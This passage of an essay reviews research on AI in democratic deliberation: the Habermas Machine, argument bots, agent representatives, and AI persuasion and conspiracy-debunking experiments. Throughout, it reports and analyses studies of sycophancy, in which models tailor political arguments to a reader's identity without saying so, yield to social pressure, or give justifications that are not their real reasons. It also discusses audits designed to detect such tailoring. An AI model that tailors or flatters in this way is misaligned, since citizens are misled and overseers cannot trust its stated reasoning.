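*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine mostly older models by telling them, without giving any arguments, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave way more often when the pressure pointed towards the right answer (40%) than when it pointed away from it (32%). On moral questions, they gave way about 37% of the time in either direction. The moral result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models initially agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only half the time on questions with two options, so they could hardly have used the benchmark's standard to filter the pressure. The models also varied a great deal, with GPT-4o changing about one moral answer in seven and GPT-4o mini nearly two in three.

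Citizens may also mention their politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy questions. Each item included evidence for both the American left and the right. The table shows how often the comments left out one side's facts or arguments, and how often they treated one position as the only defensible one.

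| What the model knew about the reader | Left out one side | Treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political identity | 20% | 30% |
| Stated opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

Most models leaned towards the reader, though one, Kimi K2.5, leaned away from stated opinions. Fu and colleagues had told the models not to mention the reader's identity, so a reader would have seen no sign that the comment was tailored. Three AI judges scored the comments. Their ratings of political slant agreed only moderately with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the lean.

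A model can also infer a user's politics without being told. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions of their political views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. When a model's description was accurate, its political explanations reflected the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

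Personal stakes may have a similar effect. In an example from *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), a model condemns a juror's misconduct when asked about "the narrator" of a story, but judges it less harshly when the user tells the same story as their own. A pensioner who tells the AI that she would lose money if budgets gave more weight to the year 2200 might get a gentler argument than her grandson.

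### Two citizens who question the same step

Suppose Ines tells the AI that she campaigns for the environment, and Tom tells it that he votes for low taxes. Both ask about step 3b, which says that a government's special duties to the living don't permit it to give other people's welfare less weight. The AI tells Ines that the living hold the planet in trust, and it tells Tom that public borrowing is a tax on people who can't yet vote against it. Both accept the step, but each has examined a different argument for it.

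Tailoring reasons to the listener isn't wrong in itself, and good teachers do it all the time. It is harmless if both reasons belong to one argument and the AI would defend each of them to either listener. But if Ines had asked about borrowing to build wind farms, the AI might have told her that such debt benefits future generations. It would then be relying on a premise with Tom that it would deny to Ines, and neither of them could discover this from their own conversation alone.

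Tailoring also makes having many readers less useful. If the AI uses the flawed step with only twenty of the hundred citizens who check ten steps each, the chance that at least one of them reads it falls from 95% to 45%. And if one of the twenty reports the flaw, the eighty who never saw it will find nothing wrong when they check their own sessions.

### Does it matter where a good argument came from?

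A defender of drill-down can reply that Marta wanted to know about budgets, not about the AI. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Even if a quirk of training led the AI to its conclusion and the AI found a sound argument only afterward, Marta can still judge that argument. By Hills's test, she could even come to understand why the conclusion is true.

This is right about arguments that contain everything a reader needs to judge them. When the AI compared the unborn to newborns, Marta could judge the comparison herself. Even GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures may be a good one, although GPT-5.2 didn't stick to it.

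Few moral arguments are entirely like this. Suppose Marta asks how much today's poor may have to give up for people in 2200, and the AI answers that it has weighed both groups' claims and finds those of the later group stronger. She has no further steps to inspect, only the AI's report that it weighed the claims, which is useful only if it is true. The report is useless if the AI would have reported the opposite to someone with different politics. The same is true of its answer if she asks what it has left out.

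An AI that may offer any reasons, not only its own, can also search for the argument Marta is most likely to accept. Suppose she starts at 50% confidence in a conclusion, and the AI can find an argument that satisfies her for 95% of true conclusions. If it can also find one for 20% of false conclusions, being satisfied should raise her confidence to 83%, but if it can find one for 80% of them, her confidence should rise only to 54%. This search would not mislead someone who never accepted a bad argument, but few citizens are that good at telling good reasons from bad. Experiments can measure how well they do it.

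Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, put more weight on faithfulness. They argue that a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations that the AI would treat as equally binding in similar cases, because people can then predict the AI's behavior and cooperate with it. They found that none of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models had investigated whether the models' justifications were the real basis for their verdicts. Their argument applies fully to an AI that will set the budget itself, but less strongly to one that only offers Marta an argument and leaves the decision to her.

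### One published tree for everybody

A partial remedy would be to publish the argument tree before anyone asks a question, and to require every answer to cite the steps it relies on. The AI could still put step 3b into plain words for Tom and use an example from his work, but it could not defend the step with a reason from outside the tree. If the tree didn't answer his question, the AI would have to tell him so. Any new reason would have to be added to the tree as a numbered step, where everyone could challenge it.

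Only Marta knew that the AI had narrowed step 3 when she asked about foreigners. If the tree had been published, the AI would have had to amend the step for everybody, and the next citizen would have started from the narrower version.

Tailoring would also become easier to detect. An auditor could ask the same question about step 3b on behalf of a hundred invented citizens with different politics, then count which steps the answers cite. The count would reveal whether left-wing and right-wing citizens were consistently given different reasons. Counting would not detect an answer that cites the right step but distorts it, so someone would also have to read a sample of the answers.

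Publishing a tree doesn't make it faithful, because the AI could have written it after reaching its conclusion on other grounds. But people could test a fixed tree as Mayne and colleagues test explanations, by using it to predict the AI's verdicts on new cases and then putting those cases to the AI in fresh sessions where it can't see the tree. According to step 4a, a given sum will do less for people in 2200 because they will probably be richer. So if the AI is told to assume that they will be poorer than people today, it should give more weight to a pound for them than to a pound now, other things being equal. If it doesn't, the tree probably omits something that influences the AI's verdicts.

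It would still be hard to check how the AI weighed the competing claims. If it published a step stating that later generations have the stronger claim, every reader would see the same step but have only the AI's assertion to support it. Critics could at least see how much of the argument depends on that step.

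## Deliberation experiments: the Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested another way of using objections to improve a shared text. Their system drafts a statement on behalf of a small group, collects the members' criticisms and writes a new draft. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas who, as they read him, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, which provided a good deal of evidence about agreement but very little about understanding.

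### From five opinions to one statement

A session lasts about an hour and covers three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. Each member first spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, averaging 65 words. Most people state a position and give some justification.

A language model then drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses what each member wrote to estimate how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system turns these estimates into a predicted ranking for each member, combines the rankings using the Schulze method (a form of ranked-choice voting), and keeps the winning statement.

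The system repeats this to produce several winning statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses some of the data, describes a case with four. The members then rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks one for them to criticise. Each member privately writes a critique. The system drafts and selects statements again with the critiques added, and the members rank the revised statements. Finally, each member chooses between the best original statement and the best revised one.

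Suppose Ines, Tom and Marta discuss the question about people born in 2200, and the first model drafts three statements:

- A. Budgets should give the welfare of people born in 2200 the same weight as ours.
- B. Budgets should prevent serious harm to people born in 2200, but meet today's urgent needs first.
- C. Budgets should serve the people who are alive to pay for them.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

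| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | C |
| Tom | C | B | A |
| Marta | B | A | C |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the statements two at a time. B wins both of its comparisons by two to one, because Tom and Marta prefer it to A, and Ines and Marta prefer it to C. Sometimes the comparisons form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of those victories. It also prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, so A or C would not have won just because the first model had drafted B twice in slightly different words.

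The outcome depends on the reward model's predictions. If it had wrongly predicted that Marta preferred A to B, A would have beaten both other statements. The members have a chance to correct such a mistake through their own rankings and critiques, but they can only rank the statements they are shown.

B wins because the two people who disagree most both put it second. The procedure doesn't check whether B is true or what supports it. That is fine for finding a text that a group can accept, but working out what a government owes to people born in 2200 is a different task.

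### Fifty-six per cent against human mediators

To see how hard the task is, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one member was chosen at random to mediate, given some training, and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The others compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, without a critique round, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, although the machine took only seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

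The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, and people tended to favour longer statements. But members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

A panel of 155 people who had not been in the groups found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and less like one person's opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the members' opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

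The machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, which the researchers had trained further on earlier participants' ratings and rankings. It did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was prompted for the task but did not have that training. Current models are much stronger than either, so 56% is probably a poor guide to how they would compare with human mediators.

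### Why the groups became less divided

Members rated their positions before and after each session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20.

In the three main sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. If one member of a group split three to two joins the majority, that group's score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups and no change in the rest. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

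The researchers also tested whether simply learning what others thought could explain the change in agreement. They had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change, so reading four other people's opinions was evidently not enough to shift it.

This control condition left out both the group statements and the critiques, so it can't separate the effect of reading a good compromise from the effect of critiquing one. The contest with human mediators suggests that critiques weren't necessary for views to converge. It had no critique round, and views also converged when the human's statement won. Tessler and colleagues called that analysis exploratory and took it to suggest that having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

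Participants also said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. In at least a quarter of rounds, then, people must have preferred the group's words while reporting no change of mind. Some of the approval may therefore reflect good drafting, since participants had five minutes to write their own paragraph and may have been glad to see a more polished version.

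### Whose views the statements reflected

Group members disagreed at the start of 77% of rounds in the main experiments. To find out whose opinions influenced the group statement, Tessler and colleagues used a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They used these numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the statement gave to each side.

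On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its size, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. The likely explanation is that the first draft suited the majority, the minority criticized it, and the second draft moved closer to the minority's views.

On balance, though, the members moved toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Dissenters gained influence over the text while their numbers fell. The data don't distinguish between dissenters who switched because they heard a better argument, which could be a good outcome, and those who settled for being mentioned, which could be a worrying one.

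The line from "disagree" to "agree" is also a crude measure of whether the minority got a fair hearing, because a statement can move towards the minority's position without including the best reason for it. Statement B is closer to Tom's view than Statement A is, but it doesn't include his reason for thinking that taxpayers should decide how to spend their taxes.

### A virtual assembly of two hundred people

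Most participants came from an online platform for paid research. To see whether the results would hold more widely, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies. It found 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions.

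Members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Because everyone had discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
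| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is fairly strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

If separate groups reach the same position, either they found the same good reasons or something pushed them all the same way, and the machine is an obvious candidate. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it, and found no clear link. This is reassuring about open bias, but the check would miss a slant in how the statements framed an issue if it didn't change how far they leaned towards either side. Every group also used the machine, so nobody knows how an hour of writing and thinking about prisons would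 have changed people's views without it.

Unlike most real assemblies, this one had no fact-finding or expert witnesses. If the members misunderstood how asylum law works, the machine had no way to correct them, and its statement of their common views would include the mistake.

### Approval without a test of understanding

The study measured what people agreed with, how good they thought a statement was, and their position on each question before and after a session. People rated their positions the second time right after the discussion, so the results can't show whether any change lasted. Ines would have counted as a success, even though her change of mind was gone three weeks later.

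The study also did not test whether participants understood the reasons on either side. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often said they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints. They may well have, but nobody asked them to explain an opponent's argument in their own words or to apply a reason to a new case, which Hills's account of understanding would require. In this study Daniel, who understood the argument but rejected it, would appear only as a dissenter who had not changed his mind.

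Even agreement with a group statement is hard to interpret. The researchers point out that someone may endorse one because it came from a fair process, without sharing every view in it. The 2026 paper describes "common ground" as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. This is a sensible aim for a committee that has to publish something, but it means a high rating for B would not show that Tom had come to believe it.

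The biggest difference from drill-down is that participants could criticise the machine's statement but could not question the machine. Suppose Marta writes in her critique, "Why should today's needs come first?" The machine uses her question as evidence of what she would accept. The next draft might add that some members doubt whether today's needs should always come first. Marta might like that draft better, but it would not answer her question.

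The machine also took all its reasons from what the members had written, so it never had to defend a moral claim of its own. The experiment therefore can't show how people would treat an argument that only the AI had worked out.

The machine's training would suit that job poorly in any case. The researchers trained it to write statements that people would approve of, which makes sense when five people need a statement they can all accept. An AI trained the same way to answer Marta's questions about 2200 would learn which answers satisfy her, whether or not they are good.

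### What the critiques added

People preferred the best statement revised after their critiques to the best original statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it for longer.

Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them for only some of the statements that people then ranked. The groups preferred the statements that took the critiques into account, and this preference held after adjusting for length. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, not only the effort of writing them.

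This is the most useful result for drill-down. The machine already had each member's opinion and reasons, but their reactions to a draft still added information. People evidently don't list all their objections in advance, and some only occur to them when they see a claim written down, as Marta's question about foreigners did.

But people can prefer a statement that is no better supported. Suppose many citizens reject step 3b, on a government's special duties to the living. A system designed to win approval could soften the step to say that governments should give future people "proper consideration". Fewer citizens would object, but the conclusion about equal weight would no longer follow. An AI that offers a moral argument has to either answer an objection or concede the step, and if it concedes, it has to change whatever depended on that step.

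### Critics of a machine for agreement

Several critics think the system has the wrong goal. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to calling it deliberation when people sit apart and deal only with a machine. He thinks people often come to see what others value through the friction of a real argument. He also asks whether participants understood opposing views better afterwards, or respected the people who held them. He argues that without measuring both, one can't tell real engagement from an illusion of consensus.

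Sætra also worries that people may examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. This worry has some support, since the panel judged that the machine's statements sounded less like one person's opinion. This risk would matter more for an AI that defends a conclusion, because a neutral tone could hide that it has taken a side.

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas wants people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but does not think a good discussion must produce it. Habermas even calls consensus "unattainable". A discussion that ends with a clear view of an irreconcilable difference can be a success, but Palomo Hernández says the machine would have to count it as a failure.

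This objection goes too far as a claim about what such a system could do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that a statement can report that a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. That would have been the best statement for Marta, Tom and Ines, because it would have shown them exactly where they disagreed. But the objection is partly right about the system in the experiments. It chose statements by how well members were likely to rank them, so it would choose a precise account of a disagreement only if members were likely to prefer that to a pleasant compromise.

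Palomo Hernández's second objection, which bears more directly on understanding, is that the machine starts with people's preferences and looks for a text that satisfies them, while deliberation should give people a chance to work out what their preferences ought to be. Some members did change their minds, so the process wasn't only adding up fixed opinions. But nobody had to defend a view to someone who rejected it or answer another person's reasons with their own, and the study can't show that reasons caused the changes.

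Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Drill-down escapes part of this criticism because it can succeed even when a person ends up disagreeing. But it is just as private. Marta would be alone with an AI and would never have to face a pensioner or an environmentalist who disagreed with her.

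### Checking where a group statement came from

In a 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that the quality of information was deliberately left out of the original design. They suggest adding an AI "expert on tap" that each person could use before the group meets to learn about the topic and test their assumptions, perhaps with answers drawn from a balanced set of vetted documents. Such an expert comes much closer to drill-down than the Habermas Machine does. They have not tested the proposal, and they warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier.

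They also worry about checking the machine's work. A member can read five opinions and see whether the statement is fair, but with a thousand she would struggle to notice if the machine had made some of them up. One of their remedies is to build the statement in layers. A thousand residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table gets a statement. The machine then looks for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters, producing 111 statements in all.

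A resident could follow her own view upwards by reading three of the statements. If her point appears in her table's statement but not in the cluster's, she knows where it was dropped. This is easier than finding a flaw in a 340-step argument, because she knows what she is looking for. She still can't tell whether the other 99 tables were treated fairly, but people at those tables can check for themselves.

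The layers look like an argument tree, but the layer under a cluster's statement contains the views of the people who contributed to it, whereas the layer under step 3 of the argument about 2200 contains reasons to believe that step. Someone who reads the lower layers of a cluster learns who holds a view and how many do, but learns why only if the summary includes their reasons.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes letting participants ask why a clause appears in a statement. The system would reply with the contributions that probably led to the clause and an estimate of its confidence. To check whether a contribution mattered, it would delete the contribution and write the clause again, much as researchers test an AI's stated reasons by altering its prompt. Participants could also challenge a clause that misrepresented them. The system is still a design,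 but it addresses a question that the Habermas Machine can't answer. The same check could also show whether a citizen's objection had changed a published moral argument.

### A bot that supplies missing arguments

ArgumentBot, a chatbot built at the University of Zurich, adds arguments to a conversation between people. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes two experiments with the bot, involving 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five typed messages for ten minutes about whether healthcare should use AI. Three times during the conversation in some groups, the bot compared what people had written with a list of arguments, picked one that nobody had mentioned, and asked whether the group had considered it.

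Groups with the bot made more distinct arguments, not counting the bot's own messages. In the first experiment, the average rose from 14.7 to 16.2. In the second, it rose from 15.4 to 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator, and by less when it appeared as an ordinary participant. Telling people that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference, although people in a survey about imagined discussions had reacted less well to AI.

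The groups gained at most two arguments after the bot posted three new ones, so members may only have been repeating or answering some of what they had just read. GPT-4o counted the arguments, and its coding matched that of human coders on 80% of a sample of comments. Vuk and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could explain the extra arguments. In several versions, people felt the discussion represented views less well, perhaps because the bot chose its arguments at random and sometimes interrupted a different conversation.

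The researchers' method for making the list may be more valuable than the bot. They surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society, then sorted the answers into separate arguments. A citizen who asked an AI what its argument about future generations had left out could compare the answer with an independent list like this one. The list would have its own gaps. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had no fringe opinions, which matters for a moral argument because an opinion that is fringe today may turn out to be right.

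### AI representatives that deliberate for people

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents take people's place in most of the discussion (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). An agent interviews a user, keeps notes on her views and joins debates for her while she is away. It writes her opinion, may propose a group statement and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. The user can review and change what her agent wrote at any time.

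Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, although the site sends a weekly email pointing to something that may need correcting. Some users may have been happy with what they saw, but there was reason to check the opinions. Those that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic, though only 33 opinions were based on interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

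The low rate of correction suggests that people may seldom use drill-down. These participants had chosen to join an experimental website, and the text was supposed to express their own views. A voter has less reason to check a single step of somebody else's argument, so a right to question an AI may do little if it depends on people remembering to use it.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using AI judges to score the results in ten debates. The statements that agents recognised as closest to their users' views tended to be vague, while those that specified who should do what by when lost support. For example, almost everyone will agree that "we should care about future generations", but they will start to disagree when a budget office has to put a number on how much weight to give people born in 2200.

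An agent might represent Marta perfectly and still leave her understanding the issue no better, since only the agent would have read the other side's reasons. Low and colleagues leave open whether people change their own views when agents deliberate for them. A user might learn something by reading the winning statement afterwards, but the site cannot distinguish a later change of mind caused by the statement from one caused by something she heard elsewhere.

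## AI dialogues that change beliefs about facts and policies

In other experiments, an AI defends a position and people can argue with it. This is closer to drill-down than the Habermas Machine, which never took a side and couldn't be argued with. These experiments measure persuasion, so they count any change of belief after a conversation, whether the person weighed the evidence or just got tired of arguing. Most concern government policies or facts, such as whether the moon landings happened. Persuading people about right and wrong may work differently, so the experiments are more relevant to factual steps like 2a, about waste stores and emissions, than to moral ones like 3b.

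### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Those who gave at least 50 counted as believers. Some of them then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and told to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. These conversations took a little over eight minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the same sentence again.

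Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20%. In the original article, the fall was 16.8 points larger than the control group's in one experiment and 12.3 points larger in the other. Belief fell by about six points even among people who called their theory extremely important to their personal beliefs. The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the old belief had returned.

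The article originally reported 2,190 participants. In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the data, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a correction with their data, which gives screened samples of 748 and 1,346 people. The primary analyses include the 2,044 of them who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The correction also limits the analysis of protest intentions to one wave of the second experiment. The main results are unchanged, in that belief still fell by about 20% and the drop was still present after two months.

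The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the original team's results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Taking the dialogue apart

People might change their minds because of the AI's evidence, or because it is patient, seems neutral or writes more than they can answer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which of these matter by removing them one at a time. Their first study had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

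| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
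| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The two changes to the rating procedure address a possible flaw in the original experiment. If the sentence a person rates includes her evidence, she may lower her rating because that evidence was wrong, while still believing the theory. Belief fell just as far when the sentence left the evidence out.

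The other comparisons are less conclusive than they look in the table. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, more than half of the full 10.9-point effect. If an appearance of neutrality accounted for three of those points, the study would probably have missed it. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each version, apart from the one without evidence, kept at least half the effect. So none of the other removed features is essential, but several of them could still contribute.

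When the AI could not use evidence, it told stories and appealed to feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It still told participants plainly that the theory was false, which should have been enough to change their beliefs if they had simply been deferring to the AI's verdict.

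Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Dialogues on Democracy*, a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Dialogues in which the AI checked and answered the claims reduced belief more than a bare statement that the claims were incorrect. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its answers to people's information or to their values.

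The instructions in *Just the Facts* banned logic and alternative explanations along with facts, though, so the comparison can't show which of these people had responded to. The result may also partly reflect annoyance among people who had carefully written out their evidence and got an anecdote in reply.

Other results in *Just the Facts* also suggest that evidence changed people's beliefs, though they are only correlations. Belief fell further when the AI's opening message rebutted the person's claims or cited sources, but rapport and storytelling made no detectable difference. Moral and political judgements made up only 6% of the AI's claims in the first study and under 2% in the second, so people had little moral argument to respond to.

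The speaker's identity also has some influence. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about two additional points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. But even those well below average in trust shifted by nearly 11 points. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) tested the AI's identity directly by telling some people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine that the chatbot was human. The chatbot's success did not depend on people thinking it was an AI, and if anything the AI label reduced its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) used three-round conversations about economic misconceptions and found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A citizen questioning an AI about public budgets may well suspect it of political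 bias.

### One message or a conversation

The second study in *Just the Facts*, which had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, tested the effect of the dialogue itself. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the group that had the usual three rounds of conversation, by 11.8 points in a group that read a single message from the AI and could not reply, and by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about something unrelated.

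After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may therefore have contributed anywhere from nothing to about two fifths of the effect. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.6 points, about a third of the dialogue's effect.

Conversation with an AI seems to change political opinions more than a written message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated political statements before and after an AI argued for a set position. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further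 than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more).

Much of this disagreement comes from how the two papers express their results. If a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a message, the message has 71% (1/1.41) of the conversation's effect, and if it is 52% more persuasive, the message has 66%. Both figures are inside the range of 58% to 101% from *Just the Facts*. The two sets of experiments may have found the same effect, which only the larger set could measure precisely.

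If the single message in *Just the Facts* really did do better, tailoring is one likely reason. Participants had already described their theory and explained what had convinced them. The AI received both answers, with instructions to respond to that reasoning, so its single message was already a reply to the participant.

Hackenburg and Tappin's own results don't clearly contradict this. Personalising the AI's arguments added only 0.4 points on average, but they measured personalisation within conversations, where people could tell the AI their reasons anyway. It might matter more in a message that nobody can answer. The researchers also assigned the issue that participants discussed, so many probably had fewer reasons to address than someone defending a conspiracy theory she already believes.

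Length may also matter. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, GPT-4 wrote about 400 words per reply in the ordinary dialogue, twice the length of the message in the British experiments. The second study used a different model, so its single message may have been longer or shorter. A longer message has room for more information, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a three-point gap between conversation and message would take ten extra claims, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. Stronger models made more claims, but the number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

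These results suggest a simpler alternative to drill-down. A citizen could write down her objections to the argument about 2200 and receive one reply to them. If beliefs about budgets behave like beliefs about conspiracies, the reply would probably change her mind almost as often as a long conversation would. This exchange would also be easier to audit, with only two short texts to read per citizen. But it would have served Marta badly. She asked her most revealing question only after the AI had conceded her point about foreigners, and a single reply would have given her no chance to ask it. Measuring persuasion doesn't capture that loss, so testing whether people learn more from a conversation than from a text would require a different kind of experiment.

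### An AI at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

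The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to about four points, though the improvement in the debaters' own scores was too small to rule out chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the coached debaters wrote roughly 50 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, the gap closed, and the two were equally persuasive to within about 1.7 points either way.

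The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that people respond to information, because Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations that their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person is open to. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, rather than respond to what the claims say.

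The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better. At similar length and speed, each of the debaters' claims seems to have had more effect.

The limits on the AI also changed its speed and the length of its replies at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Hackenburg and Wagner's team suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections. This is a serious concern for drill-down, which depends on those objections. In a typical 14-minute conversation, an unrestricted AI made a new factual claim roughly every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

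A simple precaution would be to keep the AI's answers short. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to be brief halved its word count and cut its claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of persuasion. This doesn't quite conflict with the result for debaters, because the brief AI still made about 18 claims per conversation and the study could have missed a fairly large loss. An AI meant to answer Marta's questions doesn't need to be as persuasive as possible anyway.

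### Persuasion and accuracy

A persuasive factual claim may still be false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from their British conversations. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

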